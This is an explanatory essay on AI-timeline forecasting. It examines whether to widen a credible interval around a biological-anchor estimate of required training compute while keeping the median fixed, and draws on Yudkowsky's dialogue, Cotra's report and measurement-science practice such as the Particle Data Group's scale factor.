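# Widening a credible interval around an estimate of required compute when the direction of error is unknown

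## An estimate of required compute and its unknown error

People who forecast the arrival of human-level AI often begin with an estimate of required compute, the total number of computing operations needed to train or otherwise produce an AI system of a stated ability. Nobody can check such an estimate until someone has built the system, so forecasters borrow a figure from another field, usually biology. For example, they estimate how much computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood, or how much all the brains in evolutionary history did before humans appeared, and use the result as a guide to what engineers will need. These figures are called biological anchors. The largest is more than a trillion times the smallest, and a forecaster who chooses one usually suspects that it is wrong but often cannot say whether it is too high or too low.

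One response is to keep the estimate but admit more doubt about it. A character gives this response in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue published on 1 December 2021 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, a version of Yudkowsky argues with real and invented forecasters in scenes set between 1988 and 2020. In the scene set in "2006 or thereabouts", a character called Somebody on the Internet adds up all the computation that brains performed before modern humans existed and gets 10^43 operations. Somebody concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system with a human's breadth of ability) is not coming soon. The Eliezer character rejects the figure as irrelevant.

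A bystander named Chris Humbali then tries to rescue it. Humbali had earlier defended the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast of strong AI around 2010, but he now concedes that he was relying on the wrong quantity and adopts 10^43 as his new starting point. He allows that this figure might also be wrong, but argues that a new error, "which is just as likely to be in either possible direction", means only that forecasters should widen their credible intervals and leave the median at 10^43. The Eliezer character cuts him off there.

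Humbali is a fictional character who introduces himself as the champion of good calibration and intellectual humility, though Yudkowsky thinks he understands neither. He does not represent Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation behind Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the report that Yudkowsky was mainly criticising. When the character who does represent Open Philanthropy asks whether Yudkowsky is accusing it of arguing like Humbali, the answer is "Good heavens, no!" The figure of 10^43 is also approximate. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that he has forgotten the exact number and recalls only "10^40-something". In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), written from Open Philanthropy's side, Holden Karnofsky suspects that the person in the 2006 scene never meant the number as a median. Nobody, then, may have defended the proposal in quite these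 words. The reasoning is still worth considering because it is close to what measurement scientists do with an instrument that may be off by an amount they cannot determine.

### Required compute, effective compute and dates

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP counts a total, while FLOP/s is a rate, so a machine that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Somebody's estimate of 10^43 FLOP is also a total, and it is twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^20) larger than GPT-3's.

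Required compute depends on the algorithms available, since better algorithms get the same ability out of less computation. An estimate therefore has to specify which methods it assumes. According to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to her report, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. ("Transformative" here means having an effect on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's.) Later improvements in method then count as extra effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines growth in effective compute as the increase in raw computation that would have reached the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. For example, if a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods ten times as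 efficient as those of 2020, it has used 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms.

That single multiplier is a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The multiplier therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured, and an estimate near 10^43 is far above any scale at which anyone has measured it.

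In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Mark Xu suggested thinking of the requirement as a quantity of 2020-equivalent compute. Vanessa Kosoy raised a deeper doubt by asking what that could mean if 2020 algorithms run into diminishing returns, so that nothing short of an astronomical amount of compute would be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough. Anyone who puts an interval around an estimate of required compute assumes that a true value exists. If Kosoy's worry is right, there may be no such value in the units of the estimate, or none useful for forecasting.

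Forecasters turn an estimate of required compute into a date by comparing it with supply, the compute that developers can afford, which grows as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. The forecast date is when supply meets the requirement, which itself falls as researchers find better algorithms. Forecasters who work in effective compute hold the requirement at its 2020 level and count algorithmic gains as added supply, which gives the same date. The wait is then the gap between requirement and supply, in orders of magnitude, divided by supply's yearly growth in orders of magnitude. Alexander reports that effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, the product of a 3.6-fold rise in physical compute and a threefold gain in efficiency.

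### Medians, intervals and the logarithmic scale

A figure such as 10^43 for required compute is a point estimate, a single best guess for an unknown quantity. It doesn't show how far off it might be. For that, a forecaster needs a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of values the quantity might take. The median is the value she thinks the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. A credible interval is a range she believes contains the truth with a stated probability. If her 90% interval runs from 10^40 to 10^46, she is prepared to bet nine to one that required compute lies in that range. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), from the joint committee that maintains the international rules on the subject, treats the full distribution as the most complete description of a measured quantity, which yields both the estimate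 and the interval.

Humbali proposes replacing an interval such as 10^40 to 10^46 with a wider one, perhaps 10^36 to 10^50, while leaving the median at 10^43. These intervals are symmetric around the median only on the base-10 logarithmic scale that forecasters use for required compute, where each step of one unit multiplies the number of operations by ten. If the estimate is ten times too high or ten times too low, the true value on that scale is 42 or 44, one step away in either case. In raw operations, the lower value is 9 × 10^42 below the estimate and the higher one is 9 × 10^43 above it, which is ten times as far. An interval that was symmetric in raw operations could not represent this sort of doubt, because the number of operations cannot fall below zero and the interval could therefore reach no higher than 2 × 10^43, twice the estimate.

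Besides convenience, a reason to prefer the logarithmic scale is that estimates of required compute are products. Cotra's version of the evolution calculation multiplies the computing rate of an average ancestor, which she took to be about that of a nematode worm, by the number of ancestors alive at any one time, about 10^21, and by the time since the first neurons. The result is about 10^41 FLOP. If the figure for the worm is wrong by a factor of a hundred, so is the result. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so this error moves the result by two units on a base-10 scale, whatever its original value. Cotra therefore works in orders of magnitude throughout. For instance, to get from a model's computing rate to its number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), she shifts the whole distribution down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about thirty.

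Intervals for smaller quantities can also extend by the same factor in each direction. Ho's best guess is that AI software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% credible interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Each end is a factor of five from the guess, although the lower end is eight below it and the upper end is forty above.

The choice of scale does not affect the median. If half the probability lies below 43 on the logarithmic scale, half of it lies below 10^43 operations. The mean, or probability-weighted average, does depend on the scale. If 10^42 and 10^44 operations are equally likely, the mean is about 5 × 10^43, five times the midpoint on the logarithmic scale. For a bell curve on that scale with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of one order of magnitude, the mean number of operations is about 14 times the median. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude,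 it is about 40,000 times the median. So a forecaster who widens her interval but keeps her median greatly raises her mean, because the few very large possibilities dominate it. Humbali's instruction to keep the interval centred makes sense for the median, or for the mean of the exponents, but not for the mean number of operations.

### Scatter, offset and foreseeable error

How a forecaster should respond to a possible error depends on the kind of error. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate is the truth plus an offset plus random scatter. Suppose ten researchers independently estimate how many animals with neurons were alive at a typical moment in evolutionary history. Because of scatter, some answers will be too high and others too low. Their average will probably be nearer the truth than most of the individual answers, and averaging more estimates reduces the effect of scatter further.

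Now suppose all ten researchers also assume that the average animal computed at the rate of a nematode. If the true rate was a hundred times higher, all their totals are a hundred times too low. Averaging the totals doesn't reduce this error, and their close agreement might give people false confidence. An error like this is an offset, meaning that it shifts the whole estimate in one direction. The offset has a definite size and direction, but the researchers may not know either. In that case they can't correct for it, and can only allow for it by spreading their probability further out on both sides.

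Sometimes, though, they do know something about the direction of the error. If the ten had left all vertebrates out of the count, they would know that the total could only be too low, even without knowing how large the missing amount was. In ordinary measurement, the rule for a recognised effect like this is to correct the estimate first, then give an uncertainty for what remains, including the uncertainty of the correction. A directional error, one whose direction the forecaster could have predicted from what she already knew, is a reason to move the median. She may need to widen the interval too, but a wider interval around the old median would leave half of her probability on the side she has reason to think is less likely.

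Whether an error is an unknown offset or a directional error depends on what the forecaster knows, so two people can disagree about which kind affects the same estimate of 10^43. Humbali treats the error as an unknown offset, while Yudkowsky thinks that anyone in 2006 could have seen that the figure was too high.

Much of the disagreement depends on Humbali's phrase "just as likely". If an estimate is just as likely to be too low as too high, once every source of error is counted, it is the median by definition, so the centre does not move. But a forecaster can be ignorant of an error's direction merely because she has not thought about it, and she needs some grounds in the evidence to judge that both directions are equally likely.

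Forecasters can respond in four main ways. Humbali widens the credible interval and keeps the median at the estimate. Cotra and Karnofsky read the figure more loosely, as a rough central estimate or as a soft upper bound that the true value will probably fall below. Someone who believes the error is predictable will move the median in the direction the evidence points. And a forecaster who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that how much computation evolution used has almost no bearing on how much engineers will need should stop using the figure as a centre, however wide the interval.

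## The case for widening the interval and keeping the median

Humbali's proposal has a sound defence, though the Eliezer character interrupts him before he can give it. A forecaster might have a single estimate of required compute, 10^43 FLOP. She expects some random error in it, and she also suspects that the method is biased by several orders of magnitude. She can guess the size of the bias but has no idea of its direction.

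### How an unknown offset spreads the estimate

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the true requirement and m the estimate on the same scale, so m is 43. Let s be the standard deviation of the scatter, and let b be the offset, the number of orders of magnitude by which the truth exceeds the method's average estimate. The forecaster does not know b, so she assigns it a probability distribution with standard deviation t. The distribution is symmetric about zero, so she considers an offset of +3 as likely as one of −3.

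She also needs a prior, the distribution she held for x before she saw the estimate. In the simplest version of the argument the prior is flat, which means that she considered every value of x equally plausible and lets the estimate alone decide where her probability goes. (With an informative prior she might not end up centred on 43, and some of Humbali's opponents build their case on that.)

If she learned that b was +2, she would centre her distribution on 45, and if she learned that it was −2, she would centre it on 41, with a standard deviation of s in either case. Since she doesn't know b, she averages the distributions for all possible offsets, weighting each by the probability of its offset. For every distribution centred above 43, there is another with the same weight centred equally far below, so the average is symmetric about 43 and the median does not move. The spread grows because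 the distributions have different centres. If the scatter and the offset are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, so the new standard deviation is √(s² + t²).

D'Agostini and Raso (2000), in *Uncertainties due to imperfect knowledge of systematic effects*, do the same calculation for a physical measurement whose main fault is an imperfectly known offset. They use normal distributions for both the scatter and the offset, and the result is a wider normal distribution, still centred on the observed value. Physicists had long combined uncertainties this way as a rule of thumb. D'Agostini and Raso argue that the rule follows from probability theory under specific conditions, provided that one is willing to speak of the probability of a true value, as forecasters who give credible intervals already do.

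Suppose s is 2 and t is 4. A 90% interval on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. If the forecaster ignores the offset, her interval extends 3.3 orders of magnitude each way, from 39.7 to 46.3. If she allows for it, the variance is 4 + 16 = 20 and the standard deviation is 4.47, so her interval extends 7.4 orders each way, from 35.6 to 50.4. The median is 43 in both cases.

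Most of the new width comes from the offset, because squaring exaggerates the larger of the two terms. If she spent a year improving the inputs and halved the scatter to 1, her interval would shrink only to 36.2–49.8. A more careful estimate of how many nematodes lived at one time is of little use to someone who doubts the method itself. The width depends heavily on her value for t, and 4 is only an illustration. Past errors in other fields give some idea of how large t should be.

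### What the wider interval is worth

A forecaster can use the logarithmic score to check whether widening an interval improves her forecast. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the true value, and higher is better. She expects the best score when she reports exactly what she believes, so she gains nothing by overstating or understating her uncertainty. The score is measured in nats. A forecast that scores one nat lower than another gave the true value about 2.7 times less density.

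Suppose the method underestimates by four orders of magnitude, so that the truth is scattered around 47 with a standard deviation of 2. A forecaster who knows the offset centres her distribution on 47 with the same standard deviation, and nobody can do better on average. Other forecasters can be judged by how much worse they do than her on average.

The narrow forecast has the right spread, but its centre is four orders of magnitude too low. When two bell curves have the same standard deviation s and their centres are d apart, the average loss is d²/(2s²). Here that is 16/8, or 2 nats, so the narrow forecast typically gives the true value about one-seventh of the density that the informed forecast does.

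For the widened forecast, with a standard deviation σ, the average loss is ln(σ/s) + (s² + d²)/(2σ²) − ½. The logarithm is the loss from spreading probability more thinly. The widened curve is √5 times as broad as the informed one, so this term is ln √5, or about 0.8 nats. The middle term is the loss from the truth's distance from the centre, which is (4 + 16)/40, or half a nat. The −½ subtracts the half nat that the informed forecaster also loses to scatter around her own centre. Widening therefore reduces the loss from 2 nats to about 0.8.

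To recover the remaining 0.8 nats, she would have to move her centre to 47, and she can't do that without knowing which way to go. If she moves to 39 instead and keeps her narrow interval, she is off by eight orders of magnitude and loses 8 nats. Choosing between 39 and 47 by tossing a coin would lose her 4 nats on average, compared with 2 for leaving the narrow forecast at 43 and 0.8 for widening it. Even if she knew that the offset was exactly four orders of magnitude, she would need to be right about its direction nine times in ten before a narrow forecast at 39 or 47 did better than a wide one at 43. If her evidence about the direction is weaker than that, she should move the centre part of the way and keep the interval wide.

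If the method has no offset, the narrow forecast is ideal and the widened one loses 0.4 nats. The two do equally well when the offset is about two orders of magnitude, and beyond that the narrow forecast quickly gets much worse. The table gives the average losses, and how often the truth falls inside each 90% interval, when s is 2 and the widened forecast assumes that t is 4.

| Actual offset (orders of magnitude) | Loss, narrow forecast (nats) | Loss, widened forecast (nats) | Truth inside narrow interval | Truth inside widened interval |
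|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 90% | over 99% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 74% | over 99% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 36% | 95% |
| 8 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1% | 37% |

Widening the interval makes a forecast slightly worse if the forecaster's method was sound, but much better if the method was badly off. It therefore makes sense only if large offsets are a real possibility. If her methods never had offsets of more than one order of magnitude, widening to a standard deviation of 4.47 would only make her forecast worse.

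### Even odds on direction are not enough

Humbali justifies keeping the median by saying that the new error is "just as likely" to go either way. For an offset, that condition is too weak. Suppose the forecaster thinks the truth is equally likely to be one order of magnitude below the estimate or three orders above it, apart from the usual scatter. Her distribution is then an equal mixture of a bell curve centred on 42 and another centred on 46, so her median should rise from 43 to 44. If s is 2 and she leaves her median at 43, 62% of her probability lies above it.

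A median depends only on the odds that the truth lies above or below it, but the size of the offset affects those odds once scatter is added. In the example, the offset b is equally likely to be upward or downward. If b is −1, a modest upward fluctuation puts the truth above 43, whereas if b is +3, only a large downward fluctuation puts it below. The total error is therefore more likely to be upward. The median stays at 43 if each possible upward offset has an equally likely downward offset of the same size.

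Physicists often meet this kind of asymmetry. D'Agostini and Raso give the example of a result of 1.00 that depends on three uncertain inputs. When an experimenter shifts any one input by a reasonable amount in either direction, the result falls 1.5 times as far as it rises, such as down by 0.090 or up by 0.060. Experimenters commonly keep 1.00 as the answer and attach a longer error bar on the lower side. D'Agostini and Raso's main worry is that this leaves the central value biased, because widening the error bar can't account for all of a lopsided uncertainty.

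A symmetric distribution can have two peaks. If the forecaster were sure that the method was off by exactly four orders of magnitude, but not in which direction, her distribution would peak around 39 and 47. Her median would still be 43, although she would think values near 43 only about a quarter as likely as values near either peak. Half her probability would lie on each side of the median, but in a case like this the median is a poor guess at the answer.

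### Why the median stays and the mean does not

When the forecaster widens her interval around a fixed median, her mean number of operations rises. If the logarithm of required compute follows a bell curve, the base-10 logarithm of the mean is m + 1.15σ², where m is the base-10 logarithm of the median and σ is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude. The mean is about 10^47.6 FLOP with the narrow forecast's standard deviation of 2, and about 10^66 with the widened forecast's 4.47. Her mean rises by eighteen orders of magnitude because she has admitted more doubt, although she has learned nothing new about how much compute is needed.

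If the forecaster held the mean at 10^47.6 while widening her interval, she would have to lower her median from 10^43 to about 10^24.6, which is less than two orders of magnitude above the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. Her doubt about the method would then count as strong evidence that human-level AI needs very little compute, which is absurd if she claims to know nothing about the direction of her error. A rule about keeping the centre fixed therefore has to be a rule about the median.

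The median also carries over when the forecaster asks how many such systems a fixed supply of compute could train. Since her median requirement is 10^43 operations per system, her median for the number of systems is the supply divided by 10^43. Dividing the supply by her mean requirement would not give the mean number of systems.

The scale still matters when deciding what counts as a symmetric offset. Barlow's *Systematic Errors* gives an example from particle physics. An experimenter can write the expected number of events as a rate multiplied by the apparatus's sensitivity or, equivalently, write the rate as the number of events multiplied by the inverse of the sensitivity. If she puts a 10% bell-curve uncertainty on the sensitivity, the probability of seeing three events or fewer at a certain rate is 27.2%. If she puts the same uncertainty on the inverse, the probability is 26.6%. The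 results differ because when a quantity follows a bell curve, its inverse does not. Putting the bell curve on the logarithm gives an answer in between and treats a quantity and its inverse alike.

The choice of scale hardly matters for an offset of 10%, but it determines the answer for an offset of four orders of magnitude. Humbali's rule works only on the logarithmic scale.

### How measurement scientists treat an unknown offset

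The rule has a long history outside AI forecasting. In the late 1970s the International Bureau of Weights and Measures sent a questionnaire on uncertainty to 32 national laboratories. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on what it should be. The guide that eventually established one is now available as JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which metrologists call the GUM.

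JCGM has laboratories correct for every significant effect they recognise, then assume that the remaining error has an expected value of zero and include an uncertainty for it. It replaces the old division into random and systematic uncertainties with one based on how somebody estimated them, either from the statistics of repeated observations or by other means, such as experience. It expresses both kinds as standard deviations and combines them by adding their variances. The forecaster chooses t by judgement and might get s by comparing several people's calculations, but JCGM's method treats them alike, giving a total variance of s² + t².

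Barlow uses a steel rule to distinguish an error to correct from an error to allow for. An experimenter calibrates the rule at 15 °C and then uses it in a warmer laboratory, where the metal has expanded and the marks are too far apart. If she knows both temperatures and how fast steel expands, she can correct her readings and remove the bias. If she never thinks about temperature, she has made a mistake, and only a consistency check is likely to reveal it. If she knows about the effect but did not record the laboratory temperature, and knows it only to within a few degrees, she has what Barlow calls a systematic error, which is a bias she knows exists but whose size she does not know.

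Even in that last case, the experimenter knows the ruler has expanded and her readings are therefore too short. She should correct for the most likely temperature and then allow for a few degrees either way. An interval centred on her raw readings would be right only if she could not tell whether the laboratory was warmer or colder than 15 °C. Similarly, Humbali's argument holds only if the forecaster cannot tell whether 10^43 is too high or too low.

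Krystek (2010), in *Bayesian theory of systematic measurement deviations*, says that when the expected offset is zero, the experimenter subtracts nothing from the result but must still add the offset's variance, because nobody can justify a claim to know the offset perfectly. If she knows of an offset and does not correct for it, she must add the square of the whole offset to her variance. Suppose the forecaster knows that her method runs exactly four orders of magnitude low. If she corrects for that, she can centre on 47 with a standard deviation of 2. If she stays at 43, Krystek's formula requires a standard deviation of √(4 + 16), or 4.47. That is the same width she needed when she knew nothing about the direction, but here she could have avoided the extra width by moving her median.

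These rules can apply to 10^43, even though it came from an argument about evolution and not from an instrument, because JCGM extends its guide to theoretical analyses and allows that a result may rest entirely on hypothetical data. Barlow discusses a close parallel, which physicists call a theory error. If a physicist calculates a quantity approximately, everyone who repeats the approximation gets the same slightly wrong answer, so there are no varying results from which to work out a probability. Barlow concludes that any uncertainty the physicist quotes must be a degree of belief, even if she normally avoids using degrees of belief. The same is true of required compute, because anyone who multiplies the same nematode figure by the same billion years gets the same total.

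The JCGM guide fits less well in another respect, because it is mainly concerned with well-defined quantities that have an essentially unique value. It requires the person measuring to define the quantity precisely enough for that to hold. For example, someone stating the length of a steel bar to the nearest micrometre has to specify its temperature. An incomplete definition adds to the uncertainty. Required compute is much harder to define than a length, and Kosoy doubted whether it has a usable value at all.

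### The Particle Data Group's scale factor

The closest match to Humbali's proposal is a procedure used by the Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that compiles the measured properties of subatomic particles. Experiments measuring the same property often disagree by more than their stated errors allow. At least one of the stated errors must be too small, but the group frequently can't tell which.

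The Particle Data Group's *Introduction* (2024) sets out what it does. It first takes a weighted average, in which each result counts in proportion to one over the square of its stated error. It then measures the disagreement. For each result it divides the distance from the average by the stated error and squares the answer, and the sum of these squares is called χ² (chi-squared). If N experiments have stated their errors correctly, χ² should be about N − 1. When it is moderately larger, the group multiplies the error on the average by a scale factor:

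S = √(χ² / (N − 1))

The group doesn't know which errors are too small, so it assumes that all of them are too small by the same factor. It uses S as that factor because multiplying every error by S lowers χ² to N − 1. The relative weights stay the same, so the average does too, and the group stresses that the procedure "in no way affects central values". When χ² is very large, the group may give no average.

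The Particle Data Group often uses its scale factor. *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics* (2007) reports that the group had adjusted the error in half of the 64 tables with at least three entries, by an average factor of 2.0. Other physicists have extended the method to results that depend on theory. *Averaging Results with Theoretical Uncertainties* (2008) says that when two results are inconsistent and nobody can locate the fault, both the statistical and the theoretical errors should be enlarged and the central value left unchanged.

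The mass of the charged kaon, a short-lived particle, is a good example. *Charged Kaon Mass* (Navas, 2025) gives the average of six measurements as 493.677 MeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. The error on the average would be 0.005 MeV if the experiments agreed, but they don't, so the published error is 0.013 MeV, larger by a factor of 2.4. This factor comes from the χ² of 22.4 for the five more precise experiments, since √(22.4/4) is 2.4. Most of the disagreement is between the two best measurements. One team reported 493.636 ± 0.011 MeV in 1988, and another reported 493.696 ± 0.007 MeV in 1991.

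Navas also shows how the average would change if one of these teams were wrong. The average of all 13 separate readings is 493.664 MeV. It rises to 493.687 MeV without the 1988 team's most suspicious reading and falls to 493.642 MeV without the 1991 result. The possible error is therefore about 0.02 MeV in either direction, which is very nearly an offset of known size and unknown sign.

The group does suspect which way the error runs. It thinks the 1988 reading could be the problem, perhaps because of stray gamma rays, but it has found no clear grounds for rejecting the reading and so keeps it in the average. A forecaster who followed the derivation strictly would let even a suspicion move her centre a little. The group prefers to wait for better data, and in 2026 the Particle Data Group's *K± Mass* listing still had the same average and scale factor. *Precision Test of Bound-State QED at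 Intermediate-Z with Kaonic Neon* (2025) estimates that a dedicated experiment could measure the mass to better than 0.010 MeV, but the forecaster cannot order a new measurement of required compute.

D'Agostini (2020), in *On a curious bias arising when the √(χ²/ν) scaling prescription is first applied to a sub-sample of the individual results*, objects that the procedure leaves the best value unchanged even when the individual results are highly skewed. For the kaon, it produces a broad bell curve centred between two groups of measurements, when an experienced physicist would suspect that only one group is right. He also notes that physicists enlarge errors when results disagree too much, but he knows of no case in which they reduced them when results agreed too well. Under the GUM, uncertainties should be "realistic rather than safe", and a rule that only widens them leans towards safety.

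D'Agostini's main finding is that applying the procedure twice can shift the average. The 1988 team had combined four readings of its own and, because they disagreed somewhat, had already enlarged its error by a factor of about 1.5. The larger error gave the team's result less weight when the Particle Data Group later combined it with the others. D'Agostini redid the calculation with the four original readings in place of the team's summary, and the average fell by 0.012 MeV, about the size of the error the group quotes. Widening an estimate's interval leaves its centre unchanged but reduces its influence on any later average. If a forecaster widens her interval around 10^43 and then averages it with a second estimate, weighting each by its precision, the result will be closer to the second estimate than if she had not widened.

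Erler and Ferro-Hernández (2020), in *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors*, propose a method of widening with a firmer basis. They assume that each experiment measures a slightly different quantity, because each may have its own unknown fault, and that these quantities vary around the true value with a standard deviation τ. Each experiment's variance then becomes its stated variance plus τ². The data help determine τ, which is likely to be larger the more the experiments disagree. For a large number of equally precise experiments, the method reproduces the Particle Data Group's scale factor, and the most probable value is the ordinary average. They point out that their method avoids the bias D'Agostini found if physicists pass on what they have learned about τ along with the result, but acknowledge that it would have the same bias if physicists passed on only the result.

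Adding the same τ² to every variance can move the centre, because it makes the weights more equal and so reduces the influence of precise experiments. For the neutron's lifetime, where two kinds of experiment disagree, this method gives 880.5 seconds, while the Particle Data Group's procedure gives 879.7. Widening the interval without moving the centre is therefore only an approximation for a set of unequal estimates, though it is exact for a single estimate with a flat prior.

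The scale factor also doesn't help when there is only one estimate. With one measurement, N − 1 is zero and there is no disagreement to measure, so the Particle Data Group leaves the stated uncertainty unchanged. Erler and Ferro-Hernández think this is backwards, because a scientist with only one measurement has nothing to check it against and is most exposed to an unknown fault. In their model, the variance for one experiment is its stated variance plus τ², the same sum as s² + t². But one result gives almost no information about the size of τ, so the physicist has to supply it from outside. Similarly, the forecaster's estimate of 10^43 gives her the centre of her interval, but she has to get the width from elsewhere.

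## The case for a rough centre and a soft upper bound

For her 2020 report, Cotra used biology to estimate required compute in six different ways, with medians ranging from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. She blended the six estimates into one distribution, so much of its width comes from the differences between them. She knew of errors that biased the centre in both directions and judged that they roughly cancelled.

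### How Cotra built her distribution

Five of the six anchors depend on how fast the human brain computes, which Cotra puts at about 10^15 FLOP/s. She assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. In a May 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, she explained the factor of ten as the net result of two adjustments. Human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than natural ones, as with cameras and eyes. But a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a brain, which lowers the requirement by about one order of magnitude.

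For three of the anchors she asks what it would cost to train a neural network of that size, if larger networks go on needing more data at the rate they have so far. Her formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. P is the number of parameters, with a median of about 3 × 10^14, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon, which is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

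Cotra is most uncertain about H. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but she thinks a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection seems to have produced that ability by selecting among brains over whole generations, so training a model to have it might require feedback over months or years. She considers values of H from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and divides this range into three bands, each spanning a factor of a thousand.

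The genome anchor keeps the brain-like running speed and the long horizon, but assumes the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies the brain's speed by a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. She then raises the median a thousandfold, partly because AI models already train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The evolution anchor is the calculation that starts from nematodes.

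| Anchor | Assumption | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's brain from birth to 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
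| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor suggests | not given | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor gives roughly the right answer for the algorithms of 2020. She calls the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" that errs on the high side, and thinks there is an 80% chance that that much compute or less would be enough. She reserves the last 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. She could see a case for 25%, but not for 50%, because developers had already built programs that recognised objects and controlled movement with far less compute than evolution used to produce those abilities.

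Each anchor also has a wide distribution. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra multiplies the biological figure by a skewed curve with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. The long tail points upwards for the lifetime anchor and downwards for the evolution anchor, so both are skewed towards the middle of the range. For the genome anchor, she lets the number of parameters vary by about three orders of magnitude in either direction. The horizon alone adds three orders of magnitude to the width of each neural-network anchor, and uncertainty about the brain adds more.

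The three neural-network anchors all use the figure of 10^16, so they are not independent checks on one another. If that figure is ten times too low, a brain-like model also needs more parameters and therefore more training examples, which makes all three totals nearly a hundred times too low. If the mistake is in the estimate of the brain's speed, the genome and lifetime totals are probably too low as well, by about a factor of ten.

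### The update against low values

Cotra widened her distribution more in one direction than in the other. Her first versions of some anchors, especially the lifetime anchor, gave a fair chance that developers could already have trained a transformative model. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. If that much compute, or even a few orders of magnitude more, were enough, Cotra would have expected some company to have already built a transformative model, or at least one with a huge economic effect.

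Cotra therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero. Between 10^23 and 10^27 she reduced the probability by an amount that shrank as the requirement rose, and above 10^27 she left it unchanged. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of any other anchor's. The lifetime median rose from 10^27 to 10^28, and she treated the lost probability as a reason to give that anchor less weight. Cotra had evidence about the direction of the error, so she moved the centre, which a forecaster following Humbali's rule would have left unchanged.

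The three anchors with the lowest medians have 35% of the weight between them, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%. The median of the whole distribution should therefore be around 3 × 10^34 FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude because the anchors overlap. This median is more than six orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor and much less sensitive to a mistake about evolution. If Cotra lowered that anchor from 10^41 to 10^38 FLOP, most of its probability would still lie above the overall median, which would hardly move. The median of a forecast centred on the evolution anchor would fall by the full three orders.

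The blend also gives weight to intermediate estimates. Cotra told Filan that people had tended to fall into two camps. One expected human-level AI as soon as a computer as powerful as a brain became cheap, and the other thought deep learning could not produce it and that it was perhaps 70 years off. She thought people knew too little to justify a forecast with two separate peaks. Her intermediate anchors show how training could take far more compute than running one brain-sized model without being out of reach for many decades.

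### From required compute to a central date

To get dates, Cotra projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast compute would get cheaper and how much developers would be willing to spend. According to Epoch AI, this gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century if it required more compute than the evolution anchor, so the probability for 2100 could not exceed 90%.

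Developers will use whichever working route needs the least compute, and Cotra did not claim that it would be one of those she had estimated. Suppose the route she describes needs 10^35 FLOP. If someone finds another that needs 10^32, the requirement falls to 10^32, but if the other route needs 10^38, the requirement stays at 10^35. Routes that Cotra had not thought of could therefore make her estimate too high but never too low. On its own, this directional error would be a reason to lower the median.

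Cotra meant each anchor to cover any training run of about that size, including runs that use methods nobody has yet described. The anchors don't cover a method that needs far less compute, or one that doesn't rely on a giant training run at all. She gave Filan the example of developers who train many specialised models, perhaps program some parts by hand, and so transform the economy before anyone can afford to train a single transformative model.

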